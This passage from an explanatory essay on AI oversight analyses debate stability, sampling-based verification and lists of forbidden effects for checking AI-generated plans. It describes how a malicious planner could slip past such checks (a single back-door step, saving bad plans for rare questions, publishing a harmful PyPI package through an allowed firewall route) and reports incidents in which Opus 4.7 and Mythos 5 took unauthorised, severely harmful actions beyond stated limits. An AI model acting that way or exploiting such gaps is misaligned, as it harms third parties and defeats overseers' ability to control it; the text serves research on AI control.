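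An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing this majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 claims all being right, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong, and ρ is 100.

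This is awkward for plans, because a plan is safe only if every step is safe. Checking a 1,024-step plan by repeatedly dividing it in half takes ten rounds, with ρ = 2 in each. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds, so this plan would need on the order of a thousand debates, which saves little over checking every step.

Stability is necessary only for good arguments to win, so a bad plan gains nothing from being unstable. However, the guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions. If training reaches the intended equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε now stands for a small error that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.001, that is more than 99.5% of questions, and a malicious planner could save its bad plans for the rest. The main theorem also had to change,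 because the first version defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, so they return to a single prover. An earlier result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules this out for computations in general, because if the outcome depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the outcome to stay the same when a small fraction of the answers change, which lets the verifier check a random sample. If the outcome can withstand changes to 1% of the answers, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 human judgements, however long the computation is.

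They argue that this condition is natural because human judgement is unreliable, and a conclusion that one mistaken answer could overturn has little value. That is reasonable for a review of scientific studies, but a plan with 10,000 steps and one back door fails the condition because the verdict depends on a single answer. Judging 100 random steps would find the back door only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people about each step and taking the majority answer, which corrects occasional mistakes but not a mistake that they all make.

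### Is a list of forbidden effects enough?

Reviewers could list effects that no plan may have, such as deleting backups, sending money or connecting to outside machines, and leave everything else to the planner. They may then not need a full definition of a good plan.

Distributed systems already rely on partial specifications. The Byzantine generals' conditions leave open which order to follow if the commander is a traitor. A list of forbidden effects also lets software do the checking. A firewall can block a connection without evaluating the plan behind it. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

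Stating the limits can also change what a model does. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But models can still break stated limits. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

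The objection to such lists is that, like lists of security requirements, they are never obviously complete. A fallible planner may never come across a gap, but a malicious one looks for gaps. Suppose a company's firewall allows PyPI, which its programmers need, and blocks all other outside machines. A planner with a PyPI account could still publish a harmful package, and other companies' systems would install it themselves, as 15 did in the Mythos 5 incident.

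Steps that are each permitted can also have a forbidden effect when combined. An AI may be allowed to copy customer records to a shared folder and to make a shared folder public. A rule against "leaking customer data" covers the combination, but software can't enforce the rule without a definition of leaking, and a human reviewer has to notice that the two steps together expose the records.

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it blocks anything its author forgot. But it also blocks useful actions that nobody thought of, and finding those is often the reason for using an AI planner.

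A partial specification can keep a malicious planner from causing particular kinds of harm, if software can recognise them before they happen and the planner can't change that software. It can't show that the plan is good. A list of rules lets a planner do anything the rules allow, just as the ideal model in cryptography lets an adversary do anything the chosen function allows. Before relying on such a list, a reviewer should therefore work out the most harmful plan that would satisfy every rule and decide whether it would be tolerable.
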